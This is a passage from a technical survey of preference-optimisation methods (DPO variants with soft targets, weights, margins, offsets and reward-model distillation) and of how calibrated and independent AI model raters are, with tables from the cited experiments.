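| Target of 0.8 | 1.17 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Weight of 0.6 | 1.67 | 4.04 | 6.39 |
| Margin of 1.39 | 3.32 | 5.93 | 8.29 |
| Geometric averaging | 2.03 | 5.85 | 9.79 |

The reward gap grows more slowly under geometric averaging than under DPO at first, but later becomes larger. This pattern is stronger for near-ties. At q = 0.55, where the correct gap is 0.20, geometric averaging produces a gap of 0.49 after 10 units of training, compared with 2.18 for DPO. After 1,000 units, the gap under geometric averaging is 21.8. This happens because geometric averaging is identical to plain DPO with a separate β for each pair, β(2q − 1), and a small β permits large departures from the reference model. So geometric averaging ignores near-ties only in short runs, or when other pairs determine the shared parameters. Real runs are probably short by this measure, since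 Furuta and colleagues saw the reward gap grow more modestly under geometric averaging than under DPO.

They also give a squared-error version based on IPO, which multiplies the error by (2q − 1)² and leaves the target unchanged. The soft label then acts only as a weight, and the gap is finite but the same for q = 0.6 as for q = 1. Substituting the geometric averages directly into IPO would instead divide the target by 2q − 1, so near-ties would get the largest targets.

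### DPO with an offset

*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) applies the margin loss to DPO and justifies it by adding random noise to each response's reward. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, the winner's noisy reward exceeds the loser's with probability σ(h), the Bradley–Terry probability, and exceeds it by more than Δ with probability σ(h − Δ). Minimising the loss maximises the second probability.

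They compute Δ from scores, not from vote shares. In most of their experiments it is the logarithm of the score difference d, and the loss then simplifies to

L = log(1 + d e^(−h))

When the score difference d is below 1, its logarithm is negative, so the offset reduces the margin the winner needs. The initial gradient is scaled by d/(1 + d), which is about 0.01 when d is 0.01 and 0.5, the same as in DPO, when d is 1. In the sentiment task, a classifier scores negative reviews below 0.5 and positive reviews above 1.5, so the offset is positive only when one review is positive and the other negative. For two reviews of the same kind, the offset is below −0.69, and the loss mostly reduces the pair's influence, much as a small weight would.

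The log version also did best in the ablation. It reached a reward of about 0.8 at a KL divergence of 0.4 from the starting model, while an offset equal to the raw score difference, which is never negative, reached the same reward at a divergence of about 1. This suggests that much of the benefit came from discounting near-ties rather than requiring larger leads.

In the main sentiment experiment, Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large with 14 values of β and plotted reward against KL divergence. The offset method produced all the best trade-offs with 5,000 or 10,000 preference pairs, and 66 percent of them with 7,500. In a second task, they trained GPT-Neo 2.7B to avoid toxic text. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, DPO barely reduced toxicity, while the offset method cut it almost in half. With 10,000 pairs, the two methods' results were much closer.

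"Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset" used human scores in only one test, on summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred the offset model's summaries to DPO's in 51, 50, 62, 48 and 57 percent of comparisons at five sampling temperatures. With 100 prompts per temperature, the standard error is about five points, so only the 62 percent result clearly differs from a tie. The paper didn't test soft targets on any task.

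### The PaLM 2 experiments

In 2024, Furuta and colleagues compared soft targets with geometric averaging. They got a preference probability for every pair from an instruction-tuned version of Google's PaLM 2-L, and trained the much smaller PaLM 2-XS. Their "cDPO" is DPO with those probabilities as soft targets. For plain DPO, they rounded the same probabilities to a win or a loss.

In the original datasets, most of PaLM 2-L's probabilities were either close to 0.5 or above 0.95. To get more labels in between, they built new pairs for Reddit summaries and for Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, each comparing the dataset's preferred response with one written by PaLM 2-L. They also used Plasma Plan, a dataset of step-by-step plans for everyday goals such as seeing a movie, and paired each human plan with one by PaLM 2-L. From it they made two smaller datasets with fewer confident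 labels. "Skewed" drops pairs with labels of 0.8 and above, and "Stairs" has progressively fewer pairs as confidence rises.

PaLM 2-L then compared each trained model's answers with reference answers from PaLM 2-L itself and from GPT-4. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won.

| Dataset and reference | DPO | Soft-target DPO | Geometric DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
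| Reddit, PaLM 2-L | 16.9 | 17.2 | 19.3 |
| Reddit, GPT-4 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| Helpful, PaLM 2-L | 86.2 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| Helpful, GPT-4 | 16.2 | 16.1 | 19.8 |
| Harmless, PaLM 2-L | 75.4 | 75.0 | 77.7 |
| Harmless, GPT-4 | 41.0 | 39.5 | 43.3 |
| Plasma Plan, PaLM 2-L | 83.2 | 76.0 | 85.5 |
| Plasma Plan, GPT-4 | 66.2 | 35.7 | 72.4 |
| Skewed, PaLM 2-L | 84.8 | 68.6 | 86.9 |
| Skewed, GPT-4 | 67.6 | 44.6 | 72.4 |
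| Stairs, PaLM 2-L | 82.8 | 73.2 | 84.3 |
| Stairs, GPT-4 | 65.9 | 46.2 | 68.9 |

Geometric DPO scored highest in every row, usually beating DPO by two to six points. The differences were larger on the three planning datasets, where soft-target DPO trailed DPO by 7 to 31 points. The widest gap, 35.7 against 66.2, is partly due to the scoring method, which counted a full win whenever PaLM 2-L gave the trained model's plan a probability of at least 0.5. Averaging the probabilities instead gives 45.5 for soft-target DPO, 54.3 for DPO and 55.9 for geometric DPO.

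Soft-target DPO nevertheless predicted preferences most accurately on average across three tests. Furuta and colleagues used the implied reward gaps of the models trained on Plasma Plan to predict which of two plans PaLM 2-L would prefer. All three methods did well when a human had written one of the plans, as in training. DPO's accuracy fell from 94.0 percent to 61.6 percent when GPT-4 had written that plan instead, and to 66.3 percent when GPT-3.5 had. Geometric DPO's accuracy fell less.

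### Is there an objective mismatch?

The paper's explanation is an "objective mismatch" between fitting preferences and generating text. The trained models generated answers by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word. If a model's distribution peaks at a mediocre answer, the output won't reflect how accurately the model fits people's preferences.

Furuta and colleagues constructed a problem with 100 possible actions whose rewards lie on a straight line. The 500,000 training examples cluster around the 20th and 70th actions. They fitted a reward with the soft-target, DPO and geometric losses, and computed each policy as the data distribution times exp(reward). Under the soft-target reward, the most probable action was in the low-reward cluster. Under the DPO and geometric rewards, the policy put its probability in a high-reward region.

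This result depends on β, which the formula implicitly sets to 1. In an example with only two actions, A is three times as common as B in the data, but B's reward is higher by 0.8, so people prefer B 69 percent of the time. A soft target recovers the gap of 0.8. The policy's odds of A to B are then 3 to e^0.8, or 3 to 2.2, and greedy decoding picks A. With β = 0.5 the odds are 3 to 4.95, and greedy decoding picks B, although the labels and the fitted reward are the same. Hard labels that always record B as the winner have a similar effect, because they exaggerate B's reward, which acts like a smaller β.

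The soft-target policy here is the correct solution to the KL-penalised problem at β = 1. It looks bad because the evaluation measures only reward, while the KL-penalised objective also favors staying close to the data. A developer who wants the model to favor high-reward answers more strongly can lower β and keep the accurate preferences.

More generally, a lower DPO loss need not mean a higher win rate, as Zhang and Ranganath (2025) prove in *Preference learning made easy*. One reason is that the model can drift toward bad responses outside the dataset, as Calandriello and colleagues warned. He, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Ultra-DPO*, observed something similar when they trained a model with plain DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data. As the model moved away from the reference model, its accuracy on held-out pairs kept rising, but its win rate against the reference model peaked and then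 fell.

This supports choosing checkpoints by win rate instead of by loss or accuracy, as Zhang and Ranganath recommend. But both results concern DPO itself, so they don't explain why soft targets should do worse than hard labels.

### Step size, tuning and the rater

A simpler explanation is that soft-target DPO moved the model less. Furuta and colleagues used β = 0.1 for DPO and soft-target DPO on every dataset except Reddit, and β = 0.3 for geometric DPO. The initial push on the log-ratio difference m is β(q − 0.5) for both soft methods, so it was three times as large for geometric DPO. For a label of 0.8, the initial push was 0.03 under soft-target DPO, 0.05 under DPO and 0.09 under geometric DPO. These figures may overstate the difference in practice, because the optimisers commonly used for language models largely cancel a constant factor in the gradient.

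They can't remove the stopping point. At β = 0.1, a label of 0.8 stops m at 13.9, while the other two methods set no limit. The results against PaLM 2-L's answers fit this explanation fairly well. Soft-target DPO's deficit was largest, at 16 points, on the Skewed dataset, where every target gap is below 1.39. When trained on the original pairs, many of which had labels above 0.95 and so much larger targets, soft-target DPO was within about a point of DPO on all three datasets. It was also slightly ahead when one model was trained on the helpfulness and harmlessness data together, with 72.7 percent to DPO's 71.6 on helpfulness and 72.4 to 70.3 on harmlessness. The results against GPT-4's answers fit less well, since the deficit there was largest on the full Plasma Plan data.

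The obvious test is to lower β for soft-target DPO. At β = 0.05, the label of 0.8 would let m reach 27.7. The paper reports a sweep of β from 0.1 to 0.5 on Plasma Plan for DPO and geometric DPO, but not for soft-target DPO. DPO did best at 0.1, the lowest value in the sweep, and geometric DPO did best at 0.3. On Reddit, where all three methods used β = 0.5, soft-target DPO roughly matched DPO, and geometric DPO was a little better.

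Another concern is that PaLM 2-L labelled the training pairs, wrote one response in each, wrote half of the reference answers, chose the best of the last four checkpoints and judged the final results. This favors methods that move further toward PaLM 2-L's preferences, including any that people don't share, though it doesn't directly favor any one method. In the two example goals that the paper prints for the DPO family, soft-target DPO's plans have 3 and 6 steps, DPO's have 6 and 8, and geometric DPO's have 7 and 11. The rating prompt called for "complete" and "informative" plans, so some of the difference in win rates may come from a preference for longer ones. Two examples can't establish this, and the rater did agree with human judgments on 81.3 percent of 861 pairs of plans.

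Each setting had only one training run, and the tests that gave p < 0.01 don't measure how much a second run would differ. But the planning result appeared again with another family of models. With Google's open Gemma 7B, the win rates on Plasma Plan against PaLM 2-L were 79.6 percent for DPO, 74.3 for soft-target DPO and 82.6 for geometric DPO. The three methods ranked in the same order with the 2B model. So soft-target DPO with these settings probably produces plans that are preferred less often, but the experiments don't show that targets are inherently worse than weights.

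### Later comparisons

Later studies compare related losses but don't rerun the PaLM experiment with β tuned for each method. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) tested weights and margins on human judgments. Raters said whether one response was slightly better, better or much better than the other, and the researchers used these grades, coded as 1, 2 and 3, as either the weight or the margin. Reward models trained from Llama 3.1 70B scored 92.7 percent on RewardBench with the weighted loss and 91.5 percent with either the margin loss or the plain loss.

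The advantage nearly disappeared in DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, the plain, margin and weighted versions scored 40.4, 41.1 and 41.0, with standard errors of about 1.7. On Arena Hard, another benchmark of general instructions, they scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9. Wang and colleagues had already removed the pairs whose average grade rounded to zero, 22 percent of the data. Weighting would discount those pairs most, so the test may understate how much weighting can help on unfiltered data.

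Afsharrad and colleagues added soft targets to the comparison. They trained reward models from three starting models on two datasets of graded human preferences. The table gives average RewardBench accuracy in percent.

| Starting model and data | Target | Weight | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HelpSteer2 | 72.2 | 75.7 | 80.2 |
| Mistral 7B, HelpSteer2 | 69.4 | 80.0 | 74.9 |
| Zephyr 7B, HelpSteer2 | 80.7 | 78.1 | 76.8 |
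| Llama 3.1 8B, HelpSteer3 | 80.5 | 78.1 | 77.1 |
| Mistral 7B, HelpSteer3 | 69.9 | 75.6 | 72.7 |
| Zephyr 7B, HelpSteer3 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 70.7 |

No method won consistently. On RewardBench, weights came first in three rows, targets in two and margins in one. On RM-Bench, margins came first in three, weights in two and targets in one. Targets had the lowest average on both benchmarks, but their results also varied the most on RewardBench. The targets, weights and margins were all set by hand, so different values might change the order.

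Evidence on newer DPO variants is similarly mixed. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) adjusts the margin for each pair during training. For the *PLC-DPO* benchmark, Cho and colleagues used this method to train Qwen2.5 7B on UltraFeedback. Across seven sets of prompts, its win rate against DPO ranged from 46.0 to 52.5 percent and averaged 50.1 percent. *ADPO* (2025) compared hard and soft labels in 12 synthetic scenarios. Hard labels did better in seven, mostly those with heavy or adversarial noise, while soft labels did better when the test data differed from the training data.

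Targets have a clearer advantage when the size of the reward gap matters. Afsharrad and colleagues fitted cut-offs to convert reward gaps into grades for the Llama reward models trained on HelpSteer2. On 448 held-out pairs, the predicted grade was within two grades of the human grade 78 percent of the time for the target model, 60 percent for the margin model and 44 percent for the weighted model. However, the target model had the lowest RewardBench accuracy of the three. Their own method, which learns the cut-offs along with the rewards, reached 93 percent and also had the best RewardBench accuracy in that setup. A developer who wants to read the reward gap as a degree of preference should use q as a target or learn the cut-offs, because weights and margins don't tie the gap to a particular probability. If the developer only needs to rank responses, there is some reason to try a weight first.

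## What must calibration mean when a model supplies the probability?

A soft target sets the size of the reward gap, so an overconfident label makes the gap too large. When human raters are drawn at random, their vote share approaches p* as more of them vote. A model's probability may stay wrong however many times the model is asked. For example, it can assign 0.99 to every pair on which people split 90 to 10.

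### Getting a probability from a model

Besides reading q from a rater's next-token probabilities or from its answers to repeated queries, one can simply ask it to state a probability. With a reward model, one can also divide the score difference s by a temperature T before applying the sigmoid:

q = σ(s/T)

With T = 1 this is the plain Bradley–Terry probability, and a higher T moves q toward 0.5.

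Repeated queries measure how consistently one model answers, even though they look most like a human vote. A model that strongly favors one response may give the same answer 30 times out of 30 on a pair that divides people, and the raw share of 100% then sets an infinite gap.

The order of the responses and the output format also affect a model's answer. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found that swapping the order of the responses reversed three model raters' choices on 24 to 45 percent of items. When only the output format changed, from a JSON object to a single token, one rater gave the same answer on just 47 percent of 500 items. The change moved 146 items from A to B and only 3 from B to A. Agreement rose to 95 percent when the researchers wrote the opening of the JSON object and read the next-token probabilities there. So it seems safest to read the probabilities at the point where the model would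 normally give its answer.

Averaging the probabilities from both orders, as Lee and colleagues do, stops q from depending on which response came first, but it can also pull q toward 0.5. Suppose the right label for a response is 0.9, with log-odds of 2.20, and coming first adds 2 to a response's log-odds. The rater gives 0.985 when the response comes first and 0.549 when it comes second, which average to 0.77. Averaging the log-odds instead would recover 0.9.

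### Constitutional AI and RLAIF

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic made early use of such labels in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They showed a language model a conversation, two possible replies marked (A) and (B), and one of 16 written principles, such as an instruction to pick the less harmful reply. They rescaled the model's probabilities for (A) and (B) to sum to one and trained a reward model on them. The method produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons without human labels. Soft labels gave much better results than rounding the same probabilities to 0 or 1, and they suspected this was because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated.

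Bai and colleagues had more trouble when the rater reasoned step by step before choosing, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. The reasoning typically names a winner, so the probabilities that follow are close to 0 or 1 and mostly measure whether the model will stick to the conclusion it has just written. They therefore clamped the probabilities, moving any value outside a chosen range to the nearest end. Clamping to 20–80 percent improved results slightly and 40–60 percent improved them further, so they used the narrower range. Without a clamp, the trained models learned to give more extreme responses.

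Because the raw values were nearly all extreme, the clamp turned most labels into 0.4 or 0.6. That is label smoothing with ε = 0.4. For a label of 0.99, it lowers the target gap from 4.60 to 0.41. This doesn't make the labels calibrated. If people preferred the rater's choice 80 percent of the time, 0.6 would be too low.

Lee and colleagues called their version RLAIF, for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. They used Google's PaLM 2 as the rater, in some experiments letting it write a rationale first, and trained a reward model on the soft labels. Human evaluators preferred the model trained with RLAIF to its starting point in 71 percent of comparisons on summaries and 63 percent on helpful dialogue. With human labels, the figures were 73 and 64 percent. Lee and colleagues estimate that model labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

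Lee and colleagues rounded each model label to a win or a loss before comparing it with human choices, so 0.51 and 0.99 counted the same. Their results are good for model labels, but they aren't evidence of calibration.

### Measuring and correcting overconfidence

A rater is calibrated if, for every value c, people prefer response 1 in a share c of the pairs where q = c. The usual summary of how far a rater falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the pairs into bins by q, often ten bins of equal width, and compares each bin's average q with the observed frequency f:

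ECE = Σ (n_b/N) |q_b − f_b|

Here n_b is the number of pairs in bin b, q_b is their average label, and N is the total number of pairs. Suppose a rater gives a probability of 0.9 to 600 pairs and 0.6 to another 400, and people favor response 1 in 75 percent of the first group and 60 percent of the second. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

*RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, enters each pair in both orders with opposite labels, since the order is arbitrary. Half the labels are therefore 1, and a rater that always answers 0.5 has an ECE of zero. This rater is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it sets every reward gap to zero. So ECE needs to be read alongside a measure such as the Brier score, which also penalises uninformative answers.

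Temperature scaling is the simplest correction. It divides every log-odds by a single number T, chosen to minimise the cross-entropy on held-out labels. *TUR-DPO* (2026) does this for the probabilities of a model that checks reasoning steps. If a rater gives 0.99 where 0.9 is right, T should be the ratio of their log-odds, 4.60/2.20 = 2.09. The same T turns a label of 0.8 into 0.66.

### A wrong temperature acts like a wrong β

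The soft-target loss is lowest where the implied reward gap h equals logit(q). If q = σ(s/T), then logit(q) is simply s/T. Since h = βm, the log-ratio difference at the optimum is

m = s/(Tβ)

Only the product of T and β matters, so halving T has the same effect on the final model as halving β. A rater that gives 0.99 where 0.9 is right makes the gap 2.09 times as large as it should be. At β = 0.1, m ends at 46 instead of 22, which is about the value a correct label would give at β = 0.05.

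The equivalence holds only at the end of training. The initial push on m is β(q − 0.5), so lowering the temperature strengthens it, while lowering β weakens it. The table shows this for s = 2.20.

| Setting | q | Initial push on m | Final m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T = 1, β = 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.040 | 22 |
| T = 0.5, β = 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.049 | 44 |
| T = 1, β = 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.020 | 44 |

It also assumes that every pair can reach its target. Reward-model labels make this easier because s is a difference between two scores, so the gaps add up, unlike those in the earlier example with three responses. Token probabilities needn't be consistent in this way.

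A developer who tunes β by comparing the trained models' answers has therefore already corrected for uniform overconfidence, perhaps without knowing it. Overconfidence that varies between pairs is more serious because no single β can correct it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a single global fit can't capture this variation, since the same reward score can correspond to different probabilities for a coding question and a creative writing prompt.

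Mixed datasets have a similar problem. The reward model in *Constitutional AI* learned from 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness and from model-generated comparisons on harmlessness. Clamping only the harmlessness targets shrinks the gaps between them relative to those in the helpfulness data. Some of the clamp's benefit may therefore have come from reducing the influence of the harmlessness data rather than from better probabilities.

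### Why calibration isn't enough

Calibration is an average over pairs, so errors on different kinds of pairs can cancel. Suppose a rater gives 0.7 to a set of coding pairs on which p* is 0.9, and to an equal number of writing pairs on which p* is 0.5. Among all the pairs labelled 0.7, people choose response 1 70 percent of the time. But both groups get a gap of 0.85, when the correct gap is 2.20 for the coding pairs and 0 for the writing pairs.

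One could fit a separate temperature for each type of prompt, but errors in different groups within a type may still cancel out. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* sets a much stricter standard for a collection of reward models. On every pair, the fraction of models that prefer a response must match the fraction of raters who prefer it. Testing this directly takes several votes per pair, whereas ordinary calibration can be tested with one vote per pair.

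Temperature scaling also can't change which response a rater favors. If a rater gives 0.8 to the response that most people reject, the label stays above 0.5 at any positive T. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a correction that preserved the order of the scores brought their levels closer to the reference but didn't improve the choice among responses to the same prompt.

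Calibration also depends on whose labels the rater is checked against. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one model rater's scores with those of two human panels that had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts but only 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers. The crowd's combined ratings were reliable, so noise doesn't explain the difference. The experts also predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the model did, and making the rater 64 times larger didn't close the gap. In *Whose Gold?*, by contrast, all three model raters agreed more with the crowd's majority than with the experts', by 4 to 7 percentage points. So a rater calibrated against one panel may be badly calibrated for another, and the direction of the error is hard to predict.

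The result of temperature scaling also depends on whether the held-out labels are single votes or majority labels. Suppose a rater always identifies the majority choice on pairs where people split 80 to 20. If each held-out label is the vote of one randomly chosen person, temperature scaling moves the rater's probability for the majority choice to 0.8. If the labels are majority labels, the rater is never wrong, so the best T is zero and every probability becomes 0 or 1. Correcting the rater against majority labels would therefore restore the infinite gap that soft targets are meant to remove.

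Many published figures use labels of this second kind. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports that its training method reduced ECE on RewardBench from 26.7 percent for a base model to 5.2 percent. But each RewardBench pair has one correct answer, so the figure measures how well the model's confidence predicts its own accuracy. That is valuable for mathematics or code, but it doesn't show that a label of 0.7 means 70 percent of people agree.

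Finally, calibration may not hold throughout training. Lee and colleagues point out that a reward model learns from the initial language model's responses and becomes "stale" as training changes those responses. A temperature fitted on the old responses can then be wrong for the new ones. One remedy is to retrain the reward model periodically. Another, which Lee and colleagues tried, is to have an off-the-shelf model score each new response from 1 to 10 during training. People preferred the resulting summaries to those from the reward-model version 60 percent of the time when both versions used a rater of the same size. This avoids a stale reward model, but the off-the-shelf rater may also be miscalibrated on unfamiliar responses.

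In DPO on a fixed dataset, each label belongs to a fixed pair, so it doesn't become stale in the same way. The problem returns when developers collect new pairs from the model as it trains and have a rater label them.

### Reward-model distillation

Instead of turning the score difference into a probability, one can train the language model to match it directly. Fisch and colleagues call this reward-model distillation. They first train a reward model on the preference data, then score both responses in each pair and minimise

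L = (s − βm)²

The loss is zero at m = s/β, which is also the optimum of the soft-target loss at T = 1. The two losses differ in how strongly they push toward it. If s = 5 and the implied gap has reached 3, the slope of the soft-target loss is σ(3) − σ(5) = −0.04, while the slope of distillation's squared error is −4. The soft-target loss barely distinguishes 0.95 from 0.99, but the squared error penalizes a two-unit difference in reward equally anywhere on the scale. Distillation therefore fits large scores more closely, which helps if they are right and hurts if they are overconfident.

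A reward model with finite scores gives every pair a finite target, even if it was trained on hard labels. Fisch and colleagues prove that distillation gives the same solution as the KL-penalised problem if the training pairs cover every prompt and every possible response. The proof doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model, and the pairs need no preference labels, because the reward model can score any response. In their experiments, however, they reused the preference pairs, which cover only a tiny fraction of the possible responses.

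Distillation still depends on a good reward model. For cases where it is unclear which one to trust, Fisch and colleagues propose a pessimistic version with several. Its goal is to maximise the improvement over the reference model according to whichever reward model is least favorable, minus the usual KL penalty. They turn this into the loss

L = minᵢ E[(sᵢ − βm)²] + γ KL(π_ref ‖ π)

where sᵢ is the score difference under reward model i, and γ sets the strength of the second term. The language model has to match only one of the reward models, and the second term favors one that requires little departure from the reference model. This KL divergence averages over the reference model's responses, so it grows when training makes any of them very unlikely. It thus also counteracts the loss of probability that DPO tends to cause.

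The loss doesn't always match the worst-case goal. Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability, and two reward models prefer opposite responses by the same amount. Any shift toward one response scores worse under one of the reward models, so the worst-case solution is to keep the probabilities equal. But the first term of the loss is zero only if the language model fully matches one of the two preferences. To avoid this, the set of reward models would have to include their averages.

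Fisch and colleagues tested the methods on Reddit summaries. They relabelled the preference data with an "oracle" reward model so that they could measure success exactly. They then built training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20 and 80 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent in the full relabelled data. For the pessimistic version, they trained five reward models on subsets in which the longer summary won at different rates.

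When the longer summary won in half of the training pairs or fewer, all the distillation methods beat DPO and IPO, and the version with five reward models generally did best. A language model whose data favored short summaries often best matched a reward model trained on data that favored long ones. When longer summaries won more than 60 percent of the time, distillation from a single reward model did best. Plain DPO with the second KL term added did no better than distillation, so the scores themselves seem to matter.

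The advantage was small without an artificial bias. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, with Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the rater, the five-model version beat the starting model 65.8 percent of the time, compared with 64.2 percent for DPO. In direct comparisons between the two, the five-model version won 49.7 percent and DPO won 46.9 percent. Distillation from a single reward model tied with DPO at 48.2 percent each.

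These experiments don't test whether the reward models were calibrated. In the summary experiments, Fisch and colleagues tried seven values of β between 0.01 and 100, which would have compensated for any uniform error in the scale of the scores. They also didn't compare distillation with a soft target of σ(s), so it isn't clear whether the squared error helps beyond the reward model's finite targets. The five reward models worked because the researchers knew the bias concerned length. Using different checkpoints from one reward model's training gave no gain.

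### Do models know when people are split?

A useful soft target should be closer to 0.5 on pairs that divide people. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models are poor at this. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a leading reward model at the time, gave the response it favored an average probability of 0.84 on MultiPref pairs where no rater rejected the majority's choice. On pairs where most raters declared a tie, it still gave 0.76. The first figure may be about right, but the second gives a target gap of 1.15 when the best gap is close to zero.

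They also tested whether a small reward gap identifies a split pair, by measuring the chance that a randomly chosen split pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen agreed one. Their Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49 on the two datasets, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, whether trained on majority labels or on every vote. Language models prompted to compare responses picked a winner about as often on split pairs as on agreed ones.

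Models that predict a spread of rewards for each response did somewhat better. The best scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2, which is better than guessing but far from reliable. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* continues this work and shows that comparisons alone can't determine these spreads, because doubling all the average rewards and their spreads leaves every preference probability the same. The method therefore adds outside reference points, called anchors, to fix the scale.

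*Judging with Confidence* has the most direct comparison of ways to extract q. The table gives the mean squared error (MSE) against the shares of Gemini's ten votes per pair, along with the ECE, for two small open models acting as raters.

| Source of q | Gemma 2 9B, MSE | Gemma 2 9B, ECE | Qwen 2.5 7B, MSE | Qwen 2.5 7B, ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated probability | 0.126 | 0.118 | 0.182 | 0.185 |
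| Stated after reasoning | 0.107 | 0.087 | 0.157 | 0.169 |
| Share of 10 queries | 0.125 | 0.140 | 0.192 | 0.217 |
| Share of 30 queries | 0.122 | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.208 |
| Token probabilities | 0.116 | 0.129 | 0.178 | 0.210 |
| Token probabilities, temperature-scaled | 0.084 | 0.083 | 0.117 | 0.153 |
| Trained to state probabilities | 0.076 | 0.088 | 0.089 | 0.102 |

Tripling the number of queries barely helped, as expected if repetition measures only the model's consistency. Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, cut the squared error by 28 percent for Gemma and 34 percent for Qwen. The last row did best overall, although temperature scaling had a slightly lower ECE on Gemma. Even there, an MSE of 0.076 corresponds to a typical error of 0.28, the difference between labels of 0.9 and 0.62. Random variation in ten votes accounts for at most 0.025 of that MSE.

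The trained rater learned by reinforcement on 50,000 pairs with one vote y each, receiving a reward of 1 − (q − y)² for stating q. If y is 1 with probability p*, the average reward is highest at q = p*, so exaggerating lowers it. This rater beat a version trained to imitate vote shares on 5,000 pairs with ten votes each. This suggests that a rater can learn calibration from many single votes, though the two versions also used different training algorithms. Training also made the raters less sensitive to the order of the responses. Qwen favored the same response in both orders 90 percent of the time, up from 65 percent with token probabilities.

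The main weakness is that Gemini, not people, generated the target votes under randomly assigned personas, so the table measures how well small models predict a larger one. In a separate check against the majority choice of three human raters, the trained Gemma model agreed 73 percent of the time and GPT-4 66 percent. That is encouraging for predicting the majority choice but doesn't test the probabilities.

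Other evidence on human splits is mixed. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people compared pairs of persuasive arguments and agreed only 56 percent of the time. The share of people who preferred an argument correlated with the model's choice at 0.49, rising to 0.66 on pairs the model had earlier scored as clearly different. So the model's choices carry some information about the size of the majority, but less on close pairs, where a soft target would be most useful. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) cites work by Ni and colleagues, who found that language models generally predict human disagreement poorly across several tasks.

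Disagreement between models may be a better signal of human disagreement than one model's confidence. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared a crowd's labels on 280 texts with those of 13 language models. The chance that two crowd labels differed was about 0.24 on the texts where the models agreed most and 0.38 where they agreed least. The study picked texts from these two extremes, so the relationship would probably look weaker in a random sample. It also tested labeling texts, not comparing responses.

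Standard evaluations can hide these problems. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that model raters of code summaries and commit messages often appear to match or surpass people on items where people disagree, when both are compared with one pooled human label. Matching people is easy on such items, because individual people also often disagree with the pooled label.

If a developer uses several model raters, keeping only the most accurate may be a mistake. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) combined the raters' votes into a raw probability and corrected it using labelled pairs. Keeping the full panel usually gave better probabilities than dropping weak raters, because a weak rater with a predictable bias still provides information once the correction accounts for that bias. For soft targets, the labelled pairs should include individual human votes and come from the kinds of prompts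 and responses that the raters will label.

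## What happens when raters share the same bias?

Suppose two responses are equally good, but 60 percent of raters pick the longer one only because of its length. As more raters vote, the vote share approaches 0.6, and a soft target reproduces that share exactly. If p* is defined as the preference people would have without the influence of length, then p* is 0.5, and the votes violate the condition E[Z] = p* in the theorem of Liu and colleagues.

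With ten independent raters, the share has a standard error of 0.15, which is larger than the bias of 0.1. The two are equal at 24 raters. At 1,000 raters the standard error is only 0.015, but the bias is still 0.1 because extra votes reduce only the random error.

### How many raters is a panel worth?

When raters tend to make the same errors, adding more of them also does less to reduce sampling error. If each vote has variance s² and any two raters' errors have correlation r, the average of n votes has variance

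(s²/n)(1 + (n − 1)r)

An average of k independent votes has variance s²/k, so the panel is worth

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent raters. Ten raters at r = 0.3 are worth 2.7, and no panel with that correlation is worth more than 1/r = 3.3. This matters when a few votes become a probability. With one imaginary vote per side, ten unanimous votes give a reward gap of 2.40, but 2.7 votes give only 1.31.

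In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second follows from the first, and Kohli counted a label as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human labels. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent expected from independent raters with the same individual accuracy. Letting the models reason first raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

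*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured several panels on preference pairs, and *SynthAVE* (2026) measured a panel that checks labels on products sold online.

| Panel of model raters | Raters | Mean correlation | Worth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Kohli, preference pairs | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| *SynthAVE*, product labels | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
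| Hossain and colleagues, open-weight models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, frontier and open-weight models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The three frontier models came from different companies and were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they mostly got the same pairs wrong. Their majority vote was still right on 93.3 percent of pairs, compared with 91.5 percent for the mixed panel of 11, so a panel worth more independent votes isn't necessarily more accurate.

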